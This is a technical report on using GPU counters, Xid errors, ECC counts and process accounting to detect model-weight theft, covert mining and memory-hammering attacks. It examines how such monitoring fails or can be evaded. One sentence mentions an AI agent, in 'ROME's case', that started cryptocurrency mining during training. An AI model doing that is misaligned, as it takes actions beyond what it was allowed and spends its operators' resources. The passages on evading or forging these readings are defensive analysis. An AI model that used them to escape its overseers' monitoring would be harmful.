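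| Workload | Utilization | Power | SM clock | PCIe sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0% | 44.6 W | 0 to 1,755 MHz | – |
| Training | 99.7% | 348.9 W | 1,478 MHz | – |
| Inference | 0% | under 90 W | 2,520 MHz | 627 KB/s |
| Simulated miner | 0% | 87.2 W | 2,422 MHz | 41 KB/s |
| Weight copying | 0% | 33.6 W | 210 MHz | 603 KB/s |
| Memory hammering | 100% | 237 W | 2,520 MHz | 752 KB/s |

Benda and colleagues conclude that the readings can separate all six workloads. They call the combination of power below the idle level and raised PCIe traffic "uniquely diagnostic" of weight copying. The average values in the table differ, but the PCIe figures give reason to doubt the recordings.

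#### 603 kilobytes per second

The copy loop sent slightly less data over PCIe than the small inference network and about a fifth less than the memory-hammering program. It should have sent the most, since it does nothing except copy data, while the memory-hammering program works within device memory and has no obvious reason to send anything to the host.

The figure is also far too low for the loop the paper describes. At 603 kilobytes per second, the first 1-gigabyte transfer would have taken about 28 minutes, but the recording lasted only five minutes. Jain and colleagues saw 6 gigabytes per second while loading weights on the same GPU model, which is about 10,000 times faster.

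Unlucky sampling can't explain the gap. NVML's throughput call measures over 20 milliseconds, so ten readings a second cover a fifth of the time. A continuous loop would fill most of those windows. Five minutes of sampling gives about 3,000 readings, and a single reading of 6 gigabytes per second would have raised their mean by 2 megabytes per second, more than three times the reported value.

Several faults could have produced the result, but the paper doesn't contain enough detail to choose between them. The loop might have failed to start or stopped early. The low power, the minimum clock speed and the temperature of 25 degrees, almost 5 degrees below the idle recording, would all fit an idle GPU. In that case, the remaining traffic might have come from the monitoring.

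The collector could also have been reading the wrong GPU. NVML numbers all the GPUs visible to it in a server, while CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, can renumber the ones assigned to a job. A script that uses index 0 in both may copy data from one GPU and record the counters of another. Matching GPUs by their permanent identifiers prevents this.

A unit error seems less likely. NVML returns kilobytes per second, and if the script had converted the values to megabytes without changing the label, the loop's real rate would have been 603 megabytes per second. But the same correction would give the memory-hammering program 752 megabytes per second, which is even less plausible than the original figure. Finally, the throughput call might not count copy-engine transfers correctly on that card and driver. If so, any detector relying on it would miss the main sign of a theft.

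#### The miner at zero percent

The simulated miner's zero utilization is just as doubtful, because the program ran the same kernel as the training workload, which registered 99.7 percent. Benda and colleagues attribute the zero reading to mining code that avoids the utilization counter, but their program contained no mining code. They describe its difference from training only as "divergent SM scheduling behavior".

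The program may have opened the GPU, which raised the clocks and the power, but run few kernels or none. The power draw was extremely steady, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of the mean, as it would be on a GPU with raised clocks and no work to run. Here too, the readings may have come from the wrong card. In either case, the recording would provide little evidence about real miners.

These doubts directly affect the claim that the counters can separate workloads. The miner and the inference workload both had 0 percent utilization, drew less than 90 watts and ran at high clock speeds. The miner's clock ranged from 2,370 to 2,520 megahertz, which includes the 2,520 recorded for inference. They differ most clearly in PCIe traffic, at 41 against 627 kilobytes per second, but those figures come from the counter whose readings are in doubt.

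Weight copying and idling are also hard to tell apart from a single reading. The idle GPU's clock ranged from 0 to 1,755 megahertz, which includes the copy loop's 210 megahertz. The 11-watt gap between their average power draws depends on how often the idle GPU raised its clock. Differences between cards could make the two even harder to distinguish, since the text specifies that the GPUs were the same model but not that every recording came from the same card.

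Benda and colleagues plotted averages and groups of points, but didn't train a detector or report recall and false-positive rates. They recorded each workload once, and thousands of readings from one five-minute run can't show how much the values would change on another day. They acknowledge that individual readings overlap while a GPU warms up, and say that averages or a suitable classifier would solve this.

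#### Copying from a busy GPU

Even perfect recordings of this kind would not show what a theft from a working server looks like. The copy loop could draw less power than an idle GPU because it had a GPU to itself. On a GPU serving a 70-billion-parameter model, the power, clocks and utilization would follow the users' requests, and the copy would add a few watts at most if the L40S result is any guide. Only the PCIe traffic would remain from the supposedly unique combination of low power and PCIe traffic.

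Benda and colleagues acknowledge that hardware readings may miss "passive data exfiltration". They suggest that other parts of their proposed chip, which would track the meaning of the system's activity, could detect it, but they didn't test those parts. Rahman and Tajdari's larger dataset doesn't settle the question either, because they tested only for training.

A more informative test would start by checking the counter's accuracy. The copying program would log how many bytes it sent, and the researchers would compare that log with DCGM's running total for the same GPU. NVIDIA's load generator can create PCIe traffic for an independent check. For the traffic rate, NVIDIA now recommends DCGM's profiling fields (1009 and 1010) instead of the older throughput fields (200 and 201).

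The researchers would then copy weights from a GPU while it answered requests, at several speeds from full rate down to a few megabytes per second. For comparison, they would record the same server offloading conversations and moving an idle model to host memory, and a training server saving checkpoints. They would measure recall at each speed and the false-positive rate on those legitimate transfers to find how slowly a thief must copy to avoid detection.

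## What do Xid and memory errors say about an attack?

Power, utilization and traffic vary with ordinary work, which can mask an intruder's activity. Errors are much rarer. A failed exploit or a crashed mining program may cause one, and the driver then writes an Xid report to the system log. Bugs and worn hardware cause the same reports, so an Xid's value as evidence depends on how often it occurs without an attack.

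### From a fault to a log line

When the driver detects a fault, it prints a numbered message to the operating-system kernel's log. A unit on the GPU may report the fault, as the memory management unit (MMU) does when a program uses an invalid address. The driver may also fail to reach the GPU over PCIe, or time out waiting for a reply from the GPU system processor (GSP), a small processor on the board that handles some of the driver's tasks. NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* recommends treating the error number as a starting point for investigation, because corrupted memory could in theory cause almost any of the errors.

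NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* gives this example:

`NVRM: Xid (PCI:0000:5a:00): 79, GPU has fallen off the bus.`

The brackets contain the GPU's PCIe address, and 79 is the error code. According to NVIDIA's *Working with Xid Errors*, a separate line before the first Xid gives the GPU's permanent identifier, which an analyst can use to match the address to DCGM's records.

Some messages also include a process ID. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* shows an Xid 8 message that lists process 1020 and its program, Xorg, which runs the Linux desktop. But pkg.go.dev's *xid* (2025), the documentation for a program that reads these messages, shows one Xid 79 line with an "unknown" process and another with no process field. Even a valid ID identifies only a program on that host, so linking it to a person requires other records.

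### What reaches the database

A program can register with NVML for Xid events and wait, and NVML returns the code when an error occurs. DCGM publishes the code in field 230, without the process ID or the rest of the message.

NVIDIA's definition of field 230 doesn't specify whether earlier codes remain available. The host engine may keep them in its history, but the exporter passes on only the latest value for each GPU. If a GPU raises Xid 31 and then Xid 45 within the same 30 seconds, the database receives at most one of them. That is likely to be Xid 45, which records the cleanup after a program ends, so the earlier fault, Xid 31, is lost. An operator could test this with DCGM's test command, which can inject values into some fields, by sending two codes in quick succession and checking which ones the database stores.

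An alert rule that waits for field 230 to change can also miss repeated errors. If the field holds its value until the next error, a second Xid 31 in a row leaves it unchanged. The system log has a separate line for each message, so a security team should copy the log to another machine and use field 230 only as a prompt to read it. NVIDIA also advises keeping the complete message and any accompanying Xids, because some of its diagnostic rules depend on a combination of codes.

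DCGM can notify a program directly when a condition set in a policy occurs, such as an Xid or a memory error. However, according to NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, a registration ends after one notification for that condition. If a researcher's bug triggers an Xid notification at 09:00 and the program doesn't register again, it won't be notified of an Xid caused by an exploit at 14:00.

A policy can also reset the GPU automatically after an uncorrectable memory error. The reset prepares the GPU for the next job, but it may remove evidence before anyone can examine it. A notification alone is usually better for a security team.

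### Which codes could accompany an attack?

The table groups the main codes by cause. The last column is an inference from the type of fault, because NVIDIA's descriptions cover bugs, user actions and hardware problems but not attacks.

| Cause | Xid | Ordinary explanation | Possible link to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application memory fault | 13, 31 | A program reads past the end of an array | An exploit tries an invalid address |
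| Application failure or exit | 43, 45 | A program crashes or a user cancels it | An intruder's program crashes or someone stops it |
| Illegal access over NVLink | 137 | A bug in a program that uses several GPUs | A program tries to read another GPU's memory |
| Device memory error | 48, 63, 64, 94, 95 | Memory cells fail | Memory hammering |
| NVLink failure | 74 | A connector is faulty or the GPU at the other end fails | Someone disturbs the hardware |
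| Firmware failure | 119, 120 | A firmware bug or a very demanding job | Someone tampers with the firmware or driver |
| GPU lost from the bus | 79 | A loose connection or failing hardware | Someone removes the card or interferes with its PCIe connection |

Xids 13 and 31 are more likely to expose a failed exploit than a successful one. The MMU reports a fault when a program uses an address it isn't allowed to access, so an exploit that corrupts data at valid addresses doesn't trigger one. Xid 13 is also especially ambiguous, because NVIDIA's older list of codes marks all seven of the list's cause categories as possible for that error, including programming mistakes and overheating.

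Xid 110 has a misleading name, "security fault error". NVIDIA considers it uncommon without a hardware failure and advises undoing recent hardware changes and cold-booting the server. If the operator has no record of a hardware change, a physical inspection would be reasonable, but the code doesn't establish that anyone tampered with the machine.

Application errors are most useful on a GPU that should be idle. Xids 13, 31, 43 and 45 normally come from a running program, so one on an unallocated GPU suggests a program was using it. The program may have crashed within a second, too quickly for a 30-second power reading to catch. The harmless exceptions to the busy-GPU rule also apply here.

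### How often do errors occur without an attack?

The best public figures come from Delta, a research cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues analyzed system logs covering 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, from October 2022 to March 2025, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025). They searched the logs for selected Xids and merged identical messages from the same GPU that came within five seconds of each other. They later published the work as *Story of Two GPUs* (2025).

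| Error | A100, 9.6 million GPU-hours | H100, 2.1 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| MMU fault (31) | 8,863 | 1,737 |
| GSP failure (119, 120) | 3,857 | 3 |
| NVLink failure (74) | 1,922 | 0 |
| Failed communication with the power-management unit (122, 123) | 77 | 0 |
| Row remapping after a memory error (63) | 34 | 16 |
| GPU lost from the bus (79) | 10 | 0 |
| Double-bit memory error (48) | 1 | 17 |

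Xid 31 was the most common code on both models, at about one per 1,100 GPU-hours overall. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would record about 22 a day, or 650 in a 30-day month. If attackers attempted one exploit on that cluster each month and it always caused an Xid 31, the chance that a given Xid 31 report came from the exploit would be about 0.15 percent.

Cui and colleagues left Xids 13 and 43 out of that figure because users' jobs usually cause them and the GPU remains healthy, so a team that investigated every application error would face more than 22 reports a day. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers 10,693 GPUs on Delta and two other supercomputers, with 67.77 million GPU-hours of data, but its dataset consists of memory errors, so it doesn't show how many more reports there would be.

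A server's errors are best compared with its own history. Researchers from across the United States run their own code on Delta, and new code often has bugs, but a company's inference server may run one program for months without an application error. A sudden series of Xid 31 reports on that server would deserve attention, although the first thing to check would be a recent software update.

Rare errors aren't necessarily suspicious either. At Delta's A100 rate, a GPU would fall off the bus about every 40 days in a cluster of 1,000. Cui and colleagues attribute this error mainly to loose connections and to contacts that fail as the hardware heats and cools. Someone pulling out a card is presumably rarer, so a guard's record of who entered the room would be stronger evidence of removal than a second Xid.

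The number of log lines can greatly exaggerate the number of faults, so a rule that counts messages could mistake one broken GPU for a large attack. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered a different period and set of GPUs, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) describe a memory error (Xid 95) that repeated for 17 days and produced more than a million duplicate entries. One GPU accounted for 99 percent of all Xid 95 errors.

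Timestamps are more informative because they can link an error to a job. On November 6, 2024, an H100 on Delta reported an uncorrectable memory error at 02:08:03, and 11 seconds later the scheduler recorded that the job on that server had failed. An analyst investigating a possible exploit could match timestamps in the same way to find the program running when the fault occurred.

### What error correction records

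A GPU can store extra bits in its device memory to detect and repair errors, a method called error-correcting code (ECC). *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECC on NVIDIA's workstation GPUs appears to protect each 16-byte block of data separately. The number of flipped bits in a block determines what the GPU records.

| Flipped bits | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One | ECC repairs the data | The corrected-error count rises, with no Xid for the individual error |
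| Two | ECC detects the error but can't repair it | The uncorrected-error count rises, with Xid 48 and usually a row remapping |
| Three or more | ECC may "repair" the data to a wrong value | At most an apparently corrected error |

Row remapping replaces the faulty part of memory with a spare row at the next reset. DCGM field 393 counts the rows remapped because of uncorrectable errors, and field 395 shows whether remapping has failed. DCGM also keeps volatile error counts (fields 310 and 311), which return to zero when the driver reloads, so an analyst who arrives after a restart needs the persistent counts (fields 312 and 313).

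All of this depends on ECC being on, and field 300 shows whether it is. With ECC off, the GPU can't detect a flipped bit, so bits could have flipped even if the error count is zero. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four GPU models from a cloud provider that gave them no option to turn ECC on.

### Memory hammering

Memory hammering deliberately causes bit flips, so ECC counts are the most direct evidence of it in DCGM. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack on an NVIDIA A6000. Lin and colleagues report that it caused about 16 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, and that ECC was enough to stop it and the other early attacks. An operator with ECC on would have seen a few corrected errors, which ordinary memory faults also produce.

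GPUThor, Lin and colleagues' own attack, caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the same GPU model with ECC off. With ECC on, it still caused roughly one uncorrectable error an hour, and within 18 hours one part of the memory ran out of spare rows. Delta's A100s averaged one uncorrectable error per 283,000 GPU-hours. The A100s use a different type of memory, so the comparison is rough, but hourly errors would stand out on any otherwise healthy card.

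Such errors could still come from a defective GPU. To check, the operator can move the suspected job to another card of the same model and run a known program on the first. The hardware is probably at fault if the errors stay with the first card, but the job's code needs examining if they recur on the second. High utilization does little to distinguish an attack from legitimate work, since the hammering program in the L40S test showed 100 percent utilization, as many legitimate jobs do.

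Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for sudden increases in corrected errors and row remappings, but they note that three flipped bits can corrupt data without triggering a remapping. They also note that the corrected-error count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so a flat count can mean either that an attack has ended or that the counter has stalled. An attacker can also avoid uncorrectable errors during preparation, which took about four days on the A6000, so a rule based only on Xid 48 would have missed that stage.

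An Xid may also arrive too late to prevent damage. After the GPU detects an uncorrectable error, the program can keep running for about 10 milliseconds. In one version of the exploit, Lin and colleagues gained administrator rights on the host in less than a millisecond. An attacker with those rights could then try to alter the log.

The attack worked on four Ampere workstation models: the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It caused no bit flips on the GPUs with high-bandwidth memory that Lin and colleagues tested. The A100 and H100 use this type of memory, so a memory error on one of those data-center models is much more likely to be an ordinary fault.

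Owners of the affected cards may have to look for NVIDIA's security notice themselves. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued the notice on August 21, 2026, a year after advising owners to turn on ECC. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, notes that the attack has no CVE number, the standard label for a known vulnerability. A scanner that searches only for CVE numbers would miss it.

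### Theft without an error

A thief who copies weights with valid access doesn't cause a GPU fault. The copying program reads addresses it has permission to read, and the data crosses a working link. Reading the weights doesn't change them, so ECC has no errors to correct.

Copying can cause an error only if something else goes wrong. A badly written copying program may try an invalid address and cause an Xid 31, or an administrator may stop it and cause an Xid 45. A thief might also use memory hammering to gain access first, but any memory errors would then come from the break-in, and the copy itself could still run without errors. An operator should therefore expect a log with no Xids from both a healthy server and a competent theft.

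## Why can the counters not name the user?

The counters measure a device, so they can't identify the person using it. Suppose an alert shows that a GPU sent 17.5 gigabytes to its host at 03:00, and no checkpoint or other legitimate transfer explains it. To find out who copied the data, an analyst has to join several records, most of which come from outside NVML and DCGM.

| Link | Where the record comes from | Do NVML or DCGM supply it? |
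|---|---|---|
| GPU to process | The driver's process lists and accounting records | Yes, with gaps |
| Process to operating-system account | The host's process table or audit log | No |
| Process to job or container | The scheduler, Kubernetes or the container software | Only as a label that other software provides |
| Account or job to person | Login and identity records | No |

To identify a user, an analyst might trace the GPU's permanent identifier to process 1024, that process to the account "mlee" and job 88213, and the account to the employee who owns it. This chain breaks easily. If process 1024 ends before anyone records its owner, Linux no longer has an entry to look up. Linux also reuses process IDs, so a later search for 1024 may find an unrelated program. An analyst should therefore match the process's host and start time as well as its ID.

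### What NVML records about a process

NVML can list the processes using a GPU. NVIDIA's *nvmlProcessInfo_t Struct Reference* (2026) gives each entry four fields: the process ID, the device memory in use and two numbers that identify a MIG instance. There is no field for the user. To find the account, a collector has to look up the process in the operating system while it is still running.

The process list is a snapshot, so a collector that reads it every 30 seconds will miss most two-second processes. NVML also has separate queries for compute and graphics programs. A program that uses a graphics interface such as OpenGL doesn't appear in the compute list, so a security collector needs to run both queries.

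A different NVML call reports utilization per process, with a timestamp for each sample. It covers the SMs, device memory and the video encoder and decoder, but not PCIe traffic, so it can't show which process copied the weights. The call returns samples only for processes with some utilization in the last sample period. A process that has loaded a model and is waiting for requests may therefore appear in the process list but not in the utilization samples.

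These samples can be badly wrong when processes share a GPU. In *Questions on per-process GPU utilization*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer tested two programs whose kernels ran for 0.2 and 0.3 seconds of every second. The programs registered 20 and 30 percent utilization when run separately, but when they ran together, one registered 50 percent and the other zero, whether or not their kernels overlapped. According to a reply in the thread, the calculation supports only one running process per GPU. The reply isn't official documentation and the developer used consumer cards, so an operator should repeat the test on data-center GPUs. If the result is the same, the samples could attribute all of an intruder's work to an innocent user.

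Process and device readings can also disagree. In another forum post, *Question*, a user shows a desktop program at 12 percent utilization and the whole GPU at 2 percent. Different sampling periods could explain the gap, but the user couldn't find a documented period for the process reading. An analyst therefore shouldn't subtract one process's utilization from the device's and attribute the remainder to other users.

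### Accounting mode

Process lists omit programs that have already ended, but accounting mode keeps a record of each process after it exits. That record, NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_t*, has no field that identifies a user. Its fields are GPU utilization, memory utilization, peak device memory, start time, running time and whether the process is still running.

Accounting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics* states that accounting doesn't slow the GPU but turns off whenever the driver unloads. NVIDIA therefore recommends persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. Turning accounting off also deletes its list of processes, so an operator should regularly copy the records to another machine.

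Even with accounting on, records can disappear because the driver keeps them in a circular buffer, where new records overwrite the oldest. If the buffer holds 4,000 records, a script that starts ten GPU processes a second replaces all of them in under seven minutes. When two processes have had the same ID, NVML returns only the record of the one that ended last.

The utilization figure is an average over a process's whole life. If a program runs for ten hours and mines cryptocurrency at full load for one of them, its record shows 10 percent but not when the mining took place. A newer format in NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_v2_t Struct Reference* (2026) adds running sums of utilization and a count of samples. A collector could subtract successive readings to calculate a process's average over a shorter period.

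NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about shared GPUs. *Accounting Statistics* warns of inaccurate figures when more than one process runs, but only for Kepler, a generation from 2012. *Known Issues* says that accounting supports one process per GPU at a time, without limiting this to Kepler. The broader warning is safer to follow, given the forum result on much newer cards.

*Known Issues* also describes a problem with attribution by memory use. On servers where the operating system manages device memory as part of the host's own memory, the operating system may keep a process's memory after the process ends, so a high memory reading doesn't prove that the program responsible is still running.

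### Two users and 30,000 joules

DCGM can produce a fuller report on a process, with energy, power, clock speeds and errors. Asterisks in the report mark the statistics specific to the process, which are its start and end times, total running time, peak memory and number of conflicting processes. Everything else, including energy, power and SM utilization, describes the whole device during the process's life. In NVIDIA's sample report, process 1234 ran for 110 seconds, and the 15,758 joules listed are the energy the whole device used in that time.

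Suppose users A and B share a GPU for 100 seconds. A trains a model, while B has left open a notebook that holds 2 gigabytes of device memory but computes nothing. The GPU draws 300 watts throughout, for a total of 30,000 joules.

| Entry in the report | User A | User B | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 100 s | 100 s | The process |
| Peak device memory | 60 GB | 2 GB | The process |
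| Average power | 300 W | 300 W | The GPU |
| Energy | 30,000 J | 30,000 J | The GPU |
| SM utilization | 99% | 99% | The GPU |

The two reports add up to 60,000 joules, twice what the GPU used, and B appears to have worked as hard as A. Peak memory differs, but it doesn't show who did the work. If B had been running a compute-heavy miner in 2 gigabytes while A's 60-gigabyte model sat idle, every entry in the table could have been the same.

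If the number of conflicting processes is zero, no other process shared the GPU, so the device's readings can be attributed to the process being measured, apart from the power the GPU would have drawn while idle. If the number is above zero, an analyst should treat the energy figure as a measurement of all the processes that shared the GPU.

Start times can sometimes help divide a shared reading between processes. If power rises from 200 to 300 watts just as process B starts, B probably caused the increase. This doesn't work on a GPU that has reached its power limit, because B's work would slow A's down instead of raising total power.

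#### Job reports

DCGM can also report on a job, which is useful when one job starts many processes. The client enables statistics for a group of GPUs, then sends DCGM a job ID when the job starts and again when it ends. DCGM summarises what happened on those GPUs in between. NVIDIA warns that the statistics are reliable only if recording was on before the job began, so an operator can't get reliable statistics after an alert if the job wasn't already being recorded.

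DCGM accepts whatever job ID the client supplies, so a script with access to DCGM could record a mining job under an approved project's number. A mistake could also put work under the wrong ID, for example if a script never sends the end signal and the next user's work falls into the same record. DCGM also doesn't use the operating system to confine a job to its group of GPUs, so if a job with two GPUs in its group uses a third, its report omits the third.

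### How sharing changes attribution

A device reading points to a single job only if that job has the whole GPU. Otherwise, the reading is less specific or refers to something else.

| Arrangement | How work shares the GPU | What the readings can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive allocation | One job has the whole GPU | The job, with a matching scheduler record |
| Time-slicing | Processes take turns | All the processes together |
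| Multi-Process Service | Kernels from several processes run together | Often only the service's own process |
| MIG | Each job has its own part of the hardware | The instance, for some counters |
| Virtual GPU | Each virtual machine has a share | The virtual machine |

Time-slicing gives each process the GPU for a few milliseconds before switching to the next, so a one-second average mixes hundreds of turns and a 30-second average mixes thousands. The process list can show which processes were present, but not how much each contributed to the average.

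#### The Multi-Process Service

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets small programs run on a GPU at the same time. Its server process owns the connection to the GPU and carries out work for the client programs. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that monitoring and accounting tools attribute all client behaviour to the server.

Looking up the server's owner can still lead to the right account. By default, the server runs under the same user ID as its clients, and only one user on a system can have an active server at a time. But if an administrator starts a multi-user server under root, the administrator account, the same lookup returns "root" for everyone's work.

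The MPS control tool lists each client's process ID, GPU and command. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* adds that version 3 gives every user a server with their user ID in its name. A collector that saves the client list can recover the clients' identities, although the list doesn't show how much of the GPU's power or traffic each client used.

Documentation conflicts on whether nvidia-smi lists MPS clients. *Common Tasks* says that it lists the server instead of its clients, but Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* tells administrators to look for processes marked "M+C", for MPS and compute. The behaviour may depend on the software version, so an operator can check by starting two known clients and seeing which process IDs appear.

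MPS also reports a fatal GPU fault to every client on the affected GPUs without identifying the client that caused the fault. For a memory fault, however, the MPS log includes that client's process ID, which can help when the Xid message doesn't identify a process.

#### MIG and virtual GPUs

MIG improves attribution because each instance has its own SMs and device memory. If an operator gives each instance to one job, they can match counters such as SM activity to that job. The power reading still covers the whole board, so seven users on seven instances share one reading.

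MIG also removes some process records. NVML doesn't support per-process utilization on a GPU with MIG enabled, and accounting mode is permanently off. A collector can still request the process list for one instance, or for the whole GPU if it has sufficient privileges.

Virtual GPUs divide a physical GPU between virtual machines. NVIDIA's *vGPU Utilization and Accounting*, from an older edition of the NVML manual, describes utilization readings for each virtual GPU and the processes inside it. It also describes a separate accounting mode for each virtual GPU, which matters because the ordinary accounting calls don't work on the host. A cloud provider can use these readings to identify the virtual machine, and then the customer who rented it. But the provider needs records from the customer's operating system to find the account that started a process.

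If the provider assigns a whole physical GPU to a virtual machine, the customer's driver controls the GPU and the host can't query it through NVML. The rental record still identifies the customer, but not which of the customer's employees is using the GPU.

#### Containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the host. It doesn't divide the GPU, but a process can have a different ID inside the container than on the host. In an example from NVIDIA's MPS guide, a program is process 6 inside its container and process 1024 on the host. An analyst who searches the host's log for process 6 would find the wrong program.

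Account names can be misleading too, since many containers run their programs as root. The analyst then has to find the container through the process's control group, a Linux record of which processes belong together. The container software can link that container to a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers.

Finding a pod's owner may also take several steps. Kubernetes' audit log can record which account requested a pod, but automatic controllers create many pods on users' behalf. For those pods, the analyst has to find the request that set up the controller, and that request might be months older than the pod.

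### One process, thousands of customers

Process records cannot identify which user an inference server is working for, even if the server has a GPU to itself. The server is one long-running program under a service account, and customers send it requests over the network. Every process record for the GPU therefore leads to that same program and account, regardless of whose request the server is answering.

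Finer measurements wouldn't identify the user, because modern servers combine requests. If 32 customers are waiting, the server can generate the next token for all of them in one forward pass. A single kernel then does work for all 32 customers, and the GPU reads the weights once for the whole batch. Even a complete list of kernels wouldn't show which customer was responsible for a rise in power.

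The operator can look for the user in the server's request log, which can store the time, the number of tokens and the customer's API key (the credential sent with each request). If power doubles at 14:00 and one key accounts for 80 percent of the tokens from then on, that key's requests are a likely cause. Dividing the energy among customers by token count gives only an estimate, since long prompts and generated text load the GPU differently.

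An API key identifies a customer account, which may belong to a company with many users. The company would need to check its own log to find the person behind a request.

Request logs don't help if the server itself copies the weights. An intruder who runs code inside the server process inherits its process ID, account and container. An investigator could use the GPU records to identify the correct program, but would still have to find out how the intruder got in.

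### The right account and the wrong person

Even when records correctly link GPU activity to an account, the account's owner may not be the person who used it. If someone steals mlee's password and submits a training job, the process belongs to mlee, the scheduler lists mlee as the owner, and the job runs on GPUs assigned to mlee. An operator who looks only at these records would wrongly blame mlee.

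Login records offer better evidence of who ran a job. A sign-in from an unfamiliar address, a new access key created an hour before the job or a failed second-factor check would suggest a stolen account. It is harder to identify the person behind a shared account, because six researchers who all use "ml-team" may have the same key and work from the same office. Requiring them to log in individually before switching to the team account would help tell them apart. Linux's audit system can track this because it assigns an ID at login that stays with the session when the user switches accounts.

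Some systems never record the user. On the Ray clusters that needed no password, a job could appear in the history without an authorized user having submitted it. In ROME's case, the allocation would have led to the developers who started the training rather than the agent that started the mining.

### Joining the records

Three measures can connect GPU readings to a more specific identity. They reach different levels and can be used together.

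| Measure | Identity it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive allocation with scheduler records | The job and the account that submitted it | Assumes that no other program used the GPU |
| dcgm-exporter labels | The pod or job number | Labels show the assignment, not the actual user |
| Host tracing of GPU calls | The process, and through it the account and container | Can't separate customers inside one server process |

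#### Exclusive allocation

Exclusive allocation is the simplest remedy. The scheduler gives a whole GPU to one job, and the operating system blocks that job from using the other GPUs. One script logs the job number, account, host, GPU identifier and start time, and another logs the end time. The analyst can then attribute any reading from that GPU between the two times to the job.

The script should log the GPU's permanent identifier because a scheduler's long-term records may contain only the number of GPUs assigned. On a server with eight GPUs and four two-GPU jobs, a count of two isn't enough to match a reading to a job.

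NVML's exclusive-process mode adds some protection by allowing only one process to use the GPU at a time. DCGM can restore this setting after a driver restart or GPU reset. The mode would block an intruder from starting a second process on a GPU already in use, but it would also break legitimate jobs that run several processes on one GPU. It doesn't check who owns the process, so an intruder who finds an idle GPU can still use it.

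The busy-without-a-job test covers GPUs that the scheduler has not allocated to any job. On an allocated GPU, the collector can compare the process list with the scheduler's record. If the scheduler assigned the GPU to job 88213 but process 1024 belongs to a different job, the operator has found a conflict that the power reading alone would not reveal.

#### Labels from the exporter

In Kubernetes, dcgm-exporter uses software on the local node to find which pod holds each GPU, then labels the readings with the pod, container and namespace (the project or team area that contains the pod). On a cluster with a scheduler such as Slurm, an administrator can have each job write its number to a file that the exporter reads. With these labels, an analyst can search the database directly for a job's power or PCIe traffic.

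A label shows which pod or job was assigned the GPU, not which program caused the reading. If a program outside the pod gains access to the same GPU, its traffic gets the pod's label. If a job crashes without deleting its file, the next job's readings may get the crashed job's number. Where several pods share a GPU through time-slicing, labelling the reading with every pod's name would repeat the 30,000-joule error.

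Short gaps between jobs can also produce wrong labels. Suppose job A sends data to the host at 10 gigabytes per second until it ends at 12:00:20, and job B starts on the same GPU at 12:00:25. At 12:00:30, the exporter collects a 30-second average of 6.7 gigabytes per second and labels it with job B, although job A sent all the data. An analyst should therefore check the jobs before and after any reading taken near the time a GPU is reallocated.

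#### Tracing GPU calls on the host

Host tracing records the requests that programs make to the GPU. On Linux, an operator can use eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating-system kernel. The monitor attaches to functions in NVIDIA's CUDA library, such as those that launch a GPU kernel or copy device memory to the host. When a program calls one of these functions, the monitor can save the time, process ID, user ID and control group, along with the size of any copy.

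For the unexplained transfer at 03:00, a trace might show that process 1024, under the account mlee, requested copies totalling 17.5 gigabytes in the same few seconds. This is much stronger evidence than a process list because it links a particular program to the transfer. A trace also works when two users share a GPU, since each program makes its own calls. It still can't show how much power each program used, because two kernel launches can require very different amounts of work.

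Coverage depends on where the monitor attaches. A monitor attached only to the standard CUDA library misses any program that uses its own copy. Tracing the driver's system calls shows when a program opens the GPU and allocates memory, but it doesn't show every kernel launch, because programs can submit work to the GPU without a system call each time. An operator can reduce these gaps by comparing the total size of the traced copies with DCGM's PCIe byte count. If the GPU sent 17.5 gigabytes but the traced copies total only 2 gigabytes, most of the data moved through another program or route.

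## Can the readings be trusted on a compromised host?

Most GPU readings pass through software on the server before they reach the database, so their reliability depends on who controls that software. A tenant runs ordinary programs on someone else's GPU, while an administrator, or an intruder with administrator rights, controls the operating system, the driver and the collector. Rahman and Tajdari make the same distinction between a cloud tenant and a hardware operator.

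A tenant can change the readings only by changing the work, for example by slowing down a miner, so the readings still describe what the GPU did. An administrator can suppress or falsify readings without changing the work, and a more accurate classifier doesn't help when its input is false. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) state in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

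A tenant can also gain administrator rights on the host, as Lin and colleagues showed with a memory attack. A customer who rents a whole GPU inside a virtual machine already controls the GPU's driver, so a provider that collects NVML readings from inside that machine must trust software the customer controls.

Readings that another machine stored before an intruder took control of the server are still good evidence. Earlier readings held only in DCGM's own memory can't be relied on, because the intruder now controls the host that holds them.

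### Who can read the counters?

Basic NVML readings require few privileges. In a 2025 thread on NVIDIA's forum, *gpu-metrics-devices fails with "Already under profiling"*, a user of a shared A100 cluster ran nvidia-smi without administrator rights and got the GPU's power, temperature, memory use and utilization.

By default, only administrators can access profiling counters on Linux and on Windows (from driver 419.17). NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a help page for the error other users get, explains the exceptions.

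| Reading | Who can take it on Linux |
|---|---|
| Basic NVML readings | Ordinary users with access to the GPU |
| Profiling counters, from driver 418.43 | Root and programs with the SYS_ADMIN capability |
| Profiling counters, from driver R565 | Also programs with the narrower PERFMON capability |
| Profiling counters, from driver R610 | Also users and groups to whom an administrator grants access |

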